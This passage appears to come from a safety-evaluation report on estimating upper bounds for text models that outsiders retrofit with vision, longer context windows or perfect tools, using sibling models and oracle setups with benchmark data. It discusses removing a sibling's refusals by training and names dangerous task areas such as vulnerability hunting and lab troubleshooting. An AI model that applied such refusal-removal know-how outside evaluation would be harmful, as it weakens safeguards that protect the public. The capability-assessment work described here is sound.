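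Lee and colleagues trained the adapter further on only 1,000 examples of one visual skill at a time, and for these tests they joined each question's images into one picture. The score rose from 26.2 to 56.4 per cent on matching points between images, and from 57.8 to 84.4 per cent on judging which images are most alike. Scores on the other tasks usually rose and never fell by much. An assessor should therefore not assume that a skill missing from one published retrofit will be missing from the next.

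### What the gpt-oss retrofits can do

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as text-only models. Like GLM-5.2, both use a mixture of experts, in which a router picks the experts for each token. People who have added vision to them disagree about whether training only the adapter can work with this design.

Working alone on one desktop computer built for AI, Kaufmann tried to add vision to gpt-oss-20b by training only an adapter. *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision* reports that this approach "completely fails", producing incoherent output. He concluded that the router sent image tokens to the wrong experts because it had not been trained on any. He then used a form of LoRA to adjust the language model as well, and after three and a half days of training the model could recognise objects and describe simple scenes. It could not reliably read fine print, count or handle complicated spatial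 questions. He had done 22 per cent of the training he planned and estimated that about $3,000 of computing would bring both gpt-oss models to production quality.

Other results contradict the general claim. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra both use a mixture of experts, and Lee and colleagues trained only their adapters. Autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b* also kept its language model frozen, and its publisher reports 43.7 per cent on MMMU. Kaufmann's failure may have had a simpler cause. Baseten's training error did not fall until about step 900, and its engineers found they had to avoid long image descriptions as training answers. Either problem could produce incoherent output, although Kaufmann's explanation may still be right for gpt-oss-20b.

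Autotrust reports no score without images, so it is unclear how much of the 43.7 per cent comes from vision. The score is the weakest kind of evidence about what gpt-oss-120b could do with added vision, because a much better retrofit of the smaller model already existed.

That retrofit belongs to the InternVL3.5 family. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025, *InternVL3.5*) joined an encoder with 300 million parameters to gpt-oss-20b and then updated all the parameters of both. They trained the model on about 250 billion tokens of text and images in the first stage and about 130 billion in the second, then applied reinforcement learning. It scored 72.6 per cent on MMMU, almost 29 points more than autotrust's version of a model about six times as large. Wang and colleagues published it in the same month that OpenAI released gpt-oss, so an assessor could not have treated full retraining as a distant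 possibility.

### Which siblings would have bounded the retrofits

The table sets the retrofits beside multimodal models that an assessor could have tested.

| System | Source of its vision | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Adapter only | 71.4 | 56.8 | Lee and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Adapter only | – | 62.9 | Lee and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 with Gemma 4's encoder | Adapter only | 52.0 | – | *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* |
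| gpt-oss-120b | Adapter only | 43.7 | – | autotrust |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full retraining | 72.6 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | Built in by developer | – | 79.4 | NVIDIA |
| GLM-4.5V | Built in by developer | 75.4 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5-nano | Built in by developer | 72.6 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Built in by developer | 81.8 | – | Wang and colleagues |

The scores are only roughly comparable. Lee and colleagues used 805 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, while autotrust's model and GLM-5.2-VL were tested on the full validation set of 900. According to *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI averaged three runs of that model under the official procedure. The two retrofits of GLM-5.2 differ by 19 points, and the weaker one scored below what Lee and colleagues measured for GLM-5.2 with no images at all. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap, but it also shows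 that one retrofit is weak evidence of the best that outsiders can do.

Kimi K2.6 would have been a good sibling for GLM-5.2. On MMMU-Pro it scored 22.6 points above the GLM-5.2 retrofit and 16.5 above the GLM-5.3 one. Sampling error on the retrofit scores is about two or three points, so Kimi K2.6 was clearly an upper bound for both on this test.

Z.ai's own models are harder to judge. GLM-4.5V, an earlier and much smaller vision model, scored 75.4 per cent on MMMU, only four points above the GLM-5.2 retrofit. The two were tested on different sets of questions, and the scores have a few points of sampling error, so the gap is too small to show that GLM-4.5V was the better system. GLM-4.5V also looks weak on hard science. Wang and colleagues measured it at 56.6 per cent on GPQA, a text-based test of graduate-level science, while NVIDIA lists 90.5 per cent for Kimi K2.6 on the benchmark's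 "Diamond" subset.

The closest match to GLM-5.2 in size and developer was GLM-5V-Turbo, a closed vision model that Z.ai released in April 2026. An and colleagues list it at 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active at a time, the same as GLM-5.2. In November 2026 it ranked 68th of 73 models on visual reasoning, with 31.8 per cent, according to Roboflow's *GLM 5V Turbo* (2026). The ranking is not decisive, because Roboflow sells computer-vision tools and designed the test, and many of the 73 models may be newer. But an assessor who had picked GLM-5V-Turbo for its size and developer might have had a stand-in that reasoned about images much worse than the released model would with an adapter.

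OpenAI had several possible stand-ins for gpt-oss with added vision, including o4-mini, a small closed model that could already read images, and the GPT-5 family, which it launched the same week. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of that family, would not have been a safe choice. It tied with the retrofit of gpt-oss-20b on MMMU and trailed it by 73.1 to 78.0 on MathVista, a set of maths questions with figures. The retrofit also moved ahead on MMMU, with 74.0, when Wang and colleagues let it generate several answers and had another model choose the best one, though they report no such run for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano had the higher average over all seven reasoning tests, 62.4 to 56.0, so an assessor who looked only at the average would have missed the tasks on which it fell behind.

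The full GPT-5 scored higher than the retrofit on all seven tests. Its lead ranged from about four points on MathVista to almost 30 on WeMath, another maths test, so the sibling gave a fairly tight upper bound on MathVista and a loose one on WeMath.

### How a sibling can mislead

The most common problem is that the sibling can see but reasons less well than the released model, as with GPT-5-nano and GLM-5V-Turbo. In the invented example earlier, this was enough to put the sibling's score below the retrofit's.

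Refusals can also make a sibling's score too low, as can a filter that a company selling access to the model may add to block dangerous requests before the model sees them. Suppose a sibling refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 42 per cent overall and 60 per cent on the questions it answered. The second figure is a better estimate if the refused questions were no easier than the rest. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives 72 per cent. If the threshold is 65 per cent, the first two figures suggest that the retrofit is safe, but only the third allows for the possibility that the sibling could have answered all the refused questions correctly.

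The sibling's developer may also have filtered its training data differently from the released model's developer. An adapter can let a model apply what it learned from text to images. Baseten's first version identified a photograph of Stephen Hawking 26 per cent of the time, although his name never appeared in the data used to train the adapter. GLM-5.2 could likewise recognise a contaminated cell culture in a photograph if it had read about contamination. If only the sibling's developer had filtered out virology papers, the sibling could fail on such a photograph even though it sees better. The assessor can check for this by asking both models the same questions in text. If both developers filtered their data in the same way, this check won't show a difference, but an outsider could still add the missing material later.

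General image benchmarks are also weak evidence of how well a model can help with laboratory work. MMMU includes questions on health and medicine, but they resemble exam questions, and GLM-5.2 answers many of the benchmark's questions without seeing the picture. Someone trying to find out why an experiment failed may need to compare two photographs of the same dish, read a faint band on a gel or notice that a tube is the wrong colour. The published GLM-5.2 retrofit was barely better than guessing at comparing images, and Kimi K2.6's MMMU-Pro score doesn't show how well that model would compare them. OpenAI left the image questions out of its gpt-oss tests, so those tests don't measure visual skills.

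A rough phone picture would probably not stop someone from using a retrofitted model. Lee and colleagues added noise to the MMMU-Pro images and changed their brightness and colour, and moderate changes had no clear effect on the GLM-5.3 retrofit. Only extreme changes lowered its score much, with a drop of 21 points for heavy noise and 17 points for making the images 12 times brighter.

### Choosing and testing the sibling

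The assessor should start with the text-only reasoning comparison described earlier and discard any sibling that scores lower than the released model. GLM-4.5V would probably have failed this check against GLM-5.2.

It also makes sense to test several siblings and take the highest score, because the bound holds if any one of them outscores every retrofit. For GLM-5.2, this could have meant testing both Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5V-Turbo. Counting a question as solved if any sibling solves it allows for a retrofit that combines the strengths of several models, but gives a looser bound.

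An assessor needs a model's weights to train it to stop refusing. Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, so any assessor with enough hardware can do this, but only Z.ai could have done it with GLM-5V-Turbo. After the training, the assessor should rerun a harmless image test on the sibling. If Kimi K2.6 now scored 70 per cent on MMMU-Pro instead of about 79, the training would have damaged it, and its results on the dangerous questions would be too low. Where nobody can remove the refusals, the assessor can count them as correct answers, as in the calculation above.

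The sibling should also train on images like those in the task. Lee and colleagues more than doubled one of their scores with only 1,000 examples, and an outsider with a collection of laboratory photographs could do the same with a retrofitted model. A general-purpose sibling would lack the training on the task that the outsider's model had.

The tasks should depend on the images. The assessor can run the sibling on each question with and without the picture, and drop those it answers just as well without the picture. The remaining questions should include comparisons between images, because a model that does well on single pictures may fail at comparing them. The assessor should also read a sample of the answers, since an unreadable format can hide a sibling's ability as easily as a retrofit's.

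Finally, where a suitable encoder exists, the assessor can train a quick adapter for the released model and compare it with the sibling on the same questions. If the first attempt comes close to the sibling's score, as the gpt-oss-20b retrofit did with GPT-5-nano, the assessor should reject that sibling, because other people will improve on the first attempt. A sibling that scores 20 points higher, as Kimi K2.6 did on MMMU-Pro, leaves much more room for retrofits to improve. When no sibling passes these checks, the assessor can give the released model perfect image descriptions instead.

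## Using a long-context sibling to stand in for an extended context window

A model's context window, measured in tokens, has to hold the user's instructions, any documents and the model's own earlier output. Before a model is released, an assessor can estimate what a longer window would add by testing a sibling model that the developer built with one. Meta's Llama 3 can be used to check this method, because outsiders extended its window and Meta later released a long-context version. Meta's version would have set an upper bound on some of the outside extensions but not others.

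### How outsiders lengthen a window

The Llama models and many other open ones mark positions with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The model arranges some of its internal numbers in pairs and rotates pair i by the angle

n × θᵢ

where n is the token's position in the text and θᵢ is a frequency fixed for that pair. Fast-turning pairs help the model tell neighbouring words apart, and slow-turning pairs help it tell distant parts of a text apart. A model trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens has never met the slow pairs' angles for position 30,000, so it handles such a text badly.

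An early remedy, Position Interpolation, divides every θᵢ by s = L′ / L, where L is the old window and L′ the new one. Extending the window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens makes s equal to 4, so token 32,000 gets the angles that token 8,000 used to have. According to *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024), this probably disturbs the original rhythm of the rotations. YaRN, the method that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slow pairs by the full factor, and slows those in between by an intermediate amount. It sorts the pairs by how many full turns each makes within the old window.

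Further training then adapts the model to the new angles. *YaRN* (2023) reports that this takes less than about 0.1 per cent of the original amount of training data, and describes a variant that more than doubles the window with no further training.

### Nominal and effective length

The context window a developer advertises is a nominal length, the number of tokens the software accepts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this length from the abilities to find a fact, combine many facts and reason in several steps, each of which can fail at a different length. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it still meets a chosen standard.

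The best-known test of effective length is *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024). It generates artificial texts of any length and has 13 tasks in four categories:

- retrieval, such as finding a number hidden in unrelated essays
- tracing, which means following a value through a chain of variable names
- aggregation, such as picking out the most frequent words
- answering questions.

Hsieh and colleagues first ran the RULER benchmark at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They define a model's effective length as the longest at which it meets their standard of 85.6 per cent, the score of the older Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. Their online results list InternLM2.5 7B with a nominal length of one million tokens and an effective length of 4,000.

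The same results show how one model performed without the further training. FILM-7B's developers used YaRN alone to test the model on texts longer than its 32,000-token window. Its score fell from 86.9 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 70.1 at 64,000 and 27.1 at 128,000.

Later tests are harder. NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the hidden fact, which let a model find the fact by matching. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about collections of documents, and their average score fell by 23.9 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens.

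### Llama 3 and its extensions

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and a window of 8,000 tokens. Before the end of the month, Zhang, Shao and colleagues had extended the 8B model's window to 80,000 tokens (*Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight*, 2024). The training took eight hours on one machine with eight processors, and the crucial part of the data was 3,500 long examples written by GPT-4. On questions about whole books, the original model scored 7.0 per cent and the extended one 30.9 per cent.

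By 3 May the start-up Gradient had gone further, publishing an 8B version with a window of more than a million tokens. According to Gradient's model page, the four stages of training together took about 15 hours on as many as 512 processors and used 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of Llama 3's original training data. Later in 2024 other researchers trained ProLong, a version of the 8B model with a 512,000-token window, on 41 billion tokens.

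Meta's own long-context version, Llama 3.1, followed in July with a window of 128,000 tokens. The table gives RULER scores, in per cent, from Hsieh and colleagues. K stands for thousands of tokens.

| Model | Nominal window | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 128K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 8B | 1M | 92.8 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| ProLong 8B | 512K | 94.5 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
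| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 128K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 70B | 1M | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
| GLM4 9B (Zhipu AI) | 1M | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B outscored Gradient's 8B model at every length, so it would have been a valid upper bound for that model on this test. It would not have been one for ProLong, which had nearly 30 times as much training as Gradient's model and scored 4.6 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens. The 70B sibling was well ahead of Gradient's version up to 64,000 tokens, then lost almost 22 points by 128,000 tokens and ended 5.5 points behind. A tester who had set a threshold of 70 at 128,000 tokens would have wrongly concluded from the sibling's score that the extended model would stay below it.

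GLM4 9B, a small model from another developer, would have been the best stand-in for the 8B extensions. It matched or beat both at every length in the table.

Llama 3.1 could not serve as an upper bound above 128,000 tokens, the limit of its own context window. *From 128K to 4M* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2025) reports average RULER scores, over lengths up to a million tokens, of 61.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 71.2 for ProLong and 77.8 for Gradient's model.

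Another problem is that Llama 3.1 was not public when Meta released Llama 3, so only Meta could have tested an early version, if it had one. An outside assessor might have chosen GPT-4, a far more capable model with a 128,000-token window. But GPT-4's published score on the book questions was 22.2 per cent, below the extended Llama 3's 30.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues copied the GPT-4 figure from another paper and cut the books to 80,000 tokens for their own model, so the comparison is rough.

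### The retrofit since 2025

Early context extensions often damaged the model. On HumanEval, a test of short coding problems, Xu and colleagues measured scores of 10.4 per cent for ProLong and 36.0 per cent for Gradient's 8B model. Meta had reported 62.2 per cent for the original Llama 3 8B. A long-context sibling is more likely to give an upper bound for an extended model that has lost this much ability, but extension methods have improved.

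Xu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, started from Llama 3.1 8B and extended its window from 128,000 tokens to one, two and four million. They trained each version on one billion tokens, which took between 5 and 13 hours on 256 processors, and then on short instructions for about half an hour. The one-million version averaged 62.5 per cent on standard short tests, against 61.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. On RULER, at lengths up to a million tokens, it averaged 79.1, almost 18 points higher than Llama 3.1.

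Meta had no Llama 3.1 with a million-token window, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M was available as a sibling of similar size. Its developers reported an average RULER score of 91.8 up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 86.6 for the one-million-token extension. The Qwen model would have been a sound upper bound over that range, but not necessarily at the longer lengths the extension was meant to reach.

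Many developers now build long context windows into their models. GLM-5.3, for example, accepts up to a million tokens, as do the leading closed models, according to *Beyond Context Length* (2026). Raising the nominal limit of these models would add little, but it could still matter for models with shorter windows, such as gpt-oss, whose 131,072-token window is about as long as Llama 3.1's was before Xu and colleagues extended it.

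The more important retrofit now is one that increases how much text a model can use effectively within its existing context window. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the position encoding to suit the question. On NoLiMa, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 28.5 to 46.1 per cent at lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. An assessor who looked only at the advertised window would wrongly conclude that Qwen2.5-7B needed no stand-in at these lengths.

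### Which dangerous tasks need a long window

Finding security flaws in a large program is the clearest case. A flaw may depend on a value that enters the program in one file and causes an error thousands of lines away in another. At roughly ten tokens per line, an 8,000-token context window holds about 800 lines of code, and a million-token window holds about 100,000.

Long agent runs also fill a window, because each command and its output are added to the model's input. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 128,000-token window is full after 64 steps. An attack on a company network, or a research project with many computer experiments, could easily take more steps than that.

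Many worrying tasks fit easily in 8,000 tokens, such as answering questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, advising on why a laboratory procedure failed or writing a short exploit for a known flaw. For these tasks, the assessor can usually skip testing the long-context sibling, unless the developer filtered dangerous material out of the model's training data. In that case, a user with a long window could paste in the missing papers.

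### How a long-context sibling can mislead

The sibling differs from the released model in more than its context window. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Gradient's extension even at 4,000 tokens, where window length should not matter, so part of its lead at 128,000 tokens came from other differences in training. These differences made the upper bound less likely to be too low, but using an older or smaller sibling would make that more likely.

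RULER can hide such a weakness. Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models do well on short texts, so that any decline on longer texts would be visible. As a result, GLM4 9B beat both 70B models at 128,000 tokens. That doesn't make it a suitable stand-in for a 70B model searching for security flaws, which also takes programming skill. As with vision, the assessor should first compare the two models without the added ability, in this case on short versions of the dangerous task.

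Tests that ask a model to find a single hidden fact are especially misleading. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Gradient's 8B model found a hidden passkey at every length up to a million tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B made errors within its own context window. But on LV-Eval, which asks questions about documents, Gradient's model scored 14.1 on inputs up to 128,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 scored 26.6. An assessor with only the passkey results would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. *SCOUT* (2026) warns that near-perfect results on such tests create the illusion that long context is a solved problem.

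As the context gets longer, performance drops faster on combining facts than on finding them. In the study of document questions, Qwen3 Coder's score for combining information across documents fell from 93.1 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 60.7 per cent at 200,000. If the dangerous task requires combining many facts, a sibling's score for finding one fact is at best a loose bound on performance on it.

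Outsiders can also get the benefit of a long window without lengthening it. An agent can summarize its history whenever the window fills and continue from the summary, and a search tool can supply the model with only the relevant passages. *CorpusQA* (2026) uses both kinds of system for collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens, which exceed the windows of the models it tested.

These systems might even outperform a sibling that takes in everything at once. On CorpusQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. It might score above 50.7 if software fed it the same million tokens in smaller pieces and the notes on each piece kept the details needed for the answer. The sibling's score with a full window is therefore not an upper bound for agents with short windows, and the assessor should also run the sibling with summarising software.

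### Choosing test lengths

Dominance has to hold at each length that the task may involve. If n is the length of the input, the condition from earlier becomes

s(P, T, n) ≥ max s(M + r, T, n)

for every such n. The assessor should first estimate how long the inputs to the dangerous task would be, for instance by counting the tokens in a typical target program, and then test at each doubling from 4,000 tokens up to that length and one step beyond.

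Testing only the two ends of a range of context lengths can miss a sudden drop. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined steadily with each doubling up to 128,000. Between 128,000 and a million, some lost only 5 to 15 more points, while others collapsed. Llama 3.1 70B's RULER score also dropped suddenly, falling by only 8 points between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens and then by 22 between 64,000 and 128,000.

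Using a sibling near its context limit is also risky. Xu and colleagues observed that Llama 3.1 performed worse as inputs approached its maximum length. For a task of 128,000 tokens, a sibling with a window of 256,000 or more is a safer choice.

The assessor should also vary the difficulty at each length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), the strongest closed models and some open ones did well on several of the basic tasks, most of which were 128,000 tokens long, but every model's score collapsed as the tasks became harder. Versions of medium difficulty are the useful ones for comparing the sibling with an extended model, because they avoid saturation. The assessor should vary the position of the evidence too, because models often overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

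Detecting a small gap between two models takes many questions. With 100 questions at each length and scores near 80 per cent, the difference between two models has a standard error of almost six points, which is larger than ProLong's lead over Llama 3.1 at 128,000 tokens. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is under two points.

For small models, the assessor can also extend the context window and test the extended model on the same questions. Extending Llama 3 8B took eight hours on one machine in 2024, but a model the size of GLM-5.2 would need far more hardware.

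## Giving the released model perfect tools

The oracle method keeps the released model and adds a perfect version of only the part it lacks, as in the earlier example with perfect image descriptions. This avoids the problem of a sibling that reasons less well than the released model.

Write O for the oracle tool and r for the tool that outsiders will later add. The assessor wants

s(M + r, T) ≤ s(M + O, T)

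This holds if three conditions are met. The oracle must return everything useful that the retrofit r would return, at least as accurately and as often. The model must use the oracle's output at least as well as it would use r's. And adding r must leave the model itself unchanged, because an oracle test measures the model as its developer released it.

When unsure whether to include a detail in the oracle, the assessor should include it and then measure how much of the answer it reveals. Revealing part of the answer only loosens the upper bound, but omitting something useful can give false reassurance.

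### Image descriptions written by experts

To replace an image encoder, the assessor:

1. picks questions that the model cannot answer from the text alone
2. asks two specialists to describe each image without seeing the question
3. lets the model ask follow-up questions, which a specialist answers only from what the image shows
4. asks another specialist to mark every sentence that states a conclusion, and runs the test with and without those sentences.

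The first step matters because, as with MMMU, a model can often answer without the image. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, OpenAI's o3 scored 72 per cent with the images and 67 per cent without them on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board examination. On a test like that, a model would score almost the same with a perfect description of the image as with a poor one.

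The follow-up questions are needed because specialists who haven't seen the original question will leave out details that matter. *Be My Eyes* (2025) uses the same arrangement between two models. A text-only model does the reasoning and asks another model, which can see the image, to clarify or add detail.

The hardest part is separating what a specialist sees from what a specialist concludes. If the model is asked about a photograph of a cell culture, "cloudy liquid with dark specks between the cells" describes the image, but "contaminated culture" may be the answer to the question. In *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis*, Jung, Phillipi and colleagues (2025) gave models written versions of 164 cases from a paediatric radiology textbook and asked for diagnoses. A textbook writer knows the diagnosis, so the choice of details may point towards it even if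 the text never names it.

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test of image understanding, ran models with the image removed, and again with the image and answer options but no question. An assessor can check for this in the same way, using a description in place of the image. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a model that scores 50 per cent without seeing the question is getting answers from the description or the options. A run with the options alone will show which.

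### Exactly the relevant documents

For a search tool or a longer context window, the oracle is a set of passages placed in the prompt. An expert solves the task and records every passage used. A second expert tries to solve it from those passages alone, and if they fail, the set is incomplete. To prevent leakage, the assessor should use only text from the collection that a real search tool would search, and leave out the expert's notes. A passage that states the answer is acceptable if a real search tool could have found it.

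*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of search agents on hard research questions, shows how much perfect search can change a score. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 answered 14.58 per cent of the questions with BM25, a standard keyword search method, and 93.49 per cent with all the relevant documents in its prompt. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B scored 83.25 per cent with the documents supplied, much closer to gpt-4.1 than when both had to search. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, answered only 4.11 per cent with BM25. It searched fewer than twice per question and found about 5 per cent of the relevant documents, so its score is weak evidence of what it could do with a better search tool.

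But these scores are loose bounds, since a good search tool could put gpt-4.1 anywhere between 15 and 93 per cent.

Supplying more text than necessary can also make the score too low. Qwen3-32B failed on 50 questions because the relevant documents did not fit in its context window. The assessor should trim the documents to the relevant passages and test a few lengths.

*CoSearch* (2026) describes a more realistic oracle. The agent writes its own queries, and an ordinary search engine returns a set of candidates. A program then moves any document containing the correct answer to the top of the results before the agent sees them. This can't leak anything from outside the collection. However, the program can't add documents the search engine missed, and if no candidate contains the answer, the results stay as they were. This is a good way to measure how much poor ranking hurts an agent's performance,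 but it is not an upper bound on search, because a better search engine could beat it.

### A simulator that always answers correctly

Some tools, such as a program that predicts a protein's structure, compute a result. The assessor can replace such a tool with a simulator that accepts the same requests and returns what a perfect version would return. The assessor lists the requests that an expert would make, obtains the answers from measurements or the most accurate software available, and stores them. A specialist answers requests that nobody foresaw.

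The simulator should accept badly formatted requests, since better software or a little training would soon fix the format. But it should return only what the model requests. If the model requests the structure of the wrong protein, the simulator should return that structure without comment, because choosing the protein is part of the task.

Error messages need particular care because real tools return them and a model can learn a lot from them. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents perfect records of the function calls that led to an error. It masked the entries from the test code, which would have revealed the tests the agents had to pass.

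The simulator also has to allow as many queries as the real tool would. A model that can query a tool 200 times may correct its own mistakes, and a single perfect answer at the start doesn't give it that chance.

### A person who carries out the model's requests

Some tools, such as programs that work only through windows and menus, have no interface that a model can use. A person can operate these tools for the model. The model writes a request in plain words, and the person carries it out exactly and returns the result unchanged.

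The person should not know the solution and should not choose, correct or advise, because hints on strategy would make this a different stand-in. If the person can't carry out a request, they should give a fixed reply such as "not possible". Afterwards, someone else should read the record and mark every message that gave the model information it had not asked for.

A human operator standing in for a tool is accurate but slow, so the test can bound what the tool returns but not how often an outsider can use it. If a task takes 200 requests and each takes the operator a minute, one attempt lasts more than three hours and 100 attempts last about 333 hours. Software might make all 100 attempts overnight.

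### Text descriptions against image input

Text descriptions of images can give an upper bound on what added vision would do only if the model uses the text at least as well as it would use the images. Most studies support this for current models, with some exceptions.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave more than 30 models that accept images the same questions both as text and as pictures of that text. Models that did well with text often did much worse with the pictures, and the gap grew as the pictures became harder to read.

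That result mostly concerns reading. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using 3,200 questions about chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. These fields have standard ways of presenting the same information as text or as a picture. A chess position, for example, can be a line of letters and numbers or an image of the board. The study gave 21 models the text, the picture, or both. The table shows some of the scores in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

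| Model | Text | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.9 | 51.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 35.9 |

Eighteen of the 21 models scored higher with text than with the picture. The three exceptions were small open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the table. But ten models scored higher with both than with text alone. GPT-5 gained more than five points, which is too much to be luck with 3,200 questions.

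The text and the picture held the same information, so the extra points came from how the models used it. Tang and colleagues found that models sometimes misread the written notation because of how their software splits it into tokens. An outsider could add an image encoder and a program that transcribes the picture into notation, and the resulting system might beat an oracle that supplied only the notation. The assessor can guard against this by writing the information in more than one form, such as standard chess notation followed by a list of which piece is on which square.

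SEAM is also a favourable case for descriptions, because its fields have notations that capture everything relevant. A photograph of a laboratory dish has no such notation, and a specialist describing it may not think to mention a slight change in texture. Measurements can help, such as the position and brightness of every band on a gel.

In *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a test of logical reasoning with images, text-only models answered from image descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 scored 46.9 and Alibaba's QwQ scored 41.9, both higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, which could see the images. The paper suggests that training a model on images may have damaged some of its reasoning.

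*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) varied the quality of the descriptions. It used four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to write them and an 8-billion-parameter text model to reason from them. With descriptions from the two largest Qwen models, the text model answered over 75 per cent of the questions correctly.

These descriptions were imperfect, so the scores are lower bounds on what an expert's descriptions would give. They also show that anyone can retrofit a text-only model with a describing model, without training an adapter. An assessor should therefore test the describing model's descriptions as well as the experts'. If the model's descriptions lead to higher scores, the experts have left something out.

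### The SWE-bench oracle

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a coding benchmark, shows the effect of an oracle that supplies one missing part but not another. The benchmark contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. For each one, a model had to write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the project's own tests determined whether it worked.

The projects averaged 438,000 lines, far too many for a model to read, so Jimenez and colleagues used keyword search to choose files for it. In a separate run, which they called the oracle setting, they supplied exactly the files the human developers had changed. In a stricter version, they showed only the lines the developers had changed, with 15 lines on either side.

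The following year, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let models search the project, edit files, run the code and try again, at a cost of up to $4 per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each setting.

| Model | Keyword search | Right files | Right lines | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.09 | – |
| Claude 2 | 1.97 | 4.80 | 5.93 | – |
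| GPT-4 | – | 1.74 | 3.40 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31 | – | – | 12.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79 | – | 9.39 | 10.46 |

(GPT-4's score with the right files comes from a random quarter of the tasks.)

The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo solved 3.7 times as many tasks as GPT-4 given the right lines of code. The two models may be the same, because Jimenez and colleagues compare GPT-4's 3.40 percent with an earlier score of 1.3 percent, which matches GPT-4 Turbo's result with keyword search. The gain was smaller in the only comparison that certainly uses a single model. Claude 3 Opus solved 9.39 percent of tasks with the right lines and 10.46 percent as an agent, and each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

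If an assessor in 2023 had set a threshold of 10 per cent, the oracle would have given false reassurance for both models. A modest safety margin would have prevented the mistake for Claude 3 Opus, but preventing it for GPT-4 would have required a very large one.

With the oracle, the model did not have to find the right code, but it still had to write its patch in one go, without running anything. Many patches were not in a usable format, and even with the right files, only 62.82 per cent of Claude 2's patches and 34.00 per cent of GPT-4's could be applied to the code. An agent that makes this kind of mistake sees an error message and can correct it. Jimenez and colleagues themselves wrote that the edited files might not include all the necessary context, and that letting models run their fixes against existing tests could be valuable.

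Li and colleagues later measured the parts separately. They gave newer coding agents five kinds of perfect information, one at a time:

- a test that reproduces the bug, with the command to run it
- the chain of function calls leading to the error
- the definitions of the functions that the fix would need
- the location of the necessary edits
- the existing tests that must still pass afterwards.

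Every kind helped, and the test that reproduces the bug helped most on all three benchmarks. The location of the edits, roughly what the 2023 oracle had supplied, ranked fourth on two benchmarks and second on the third.

The experiment leaked grading information to the agent, because the reproduction tests also decided whether the agent had succeeded. Li and colleagues recognised that ordinary agents might not be able to work out the grading criteria that these tests reveal, so they repeated the experiment with a stronger model gathering each kind of information and a weaker one using it. The kinds of information kept the same order of usefulness. Assessors can use the same arrangement when a perfect tool gives a bound that is too loose, since a stronger model's output is closer to what a real tool might return.

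A perfect tool may also add almost nothing. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), giving GPT-5.3 Codex summaries known to be relevant raised the share of tasks it solved from 22.60 to 23.94 per cent. This shows only that missing summaries were not what held the agent back. The second figure is not a ceiling, because a retrofit that supplied something else might still raise the score a lot.

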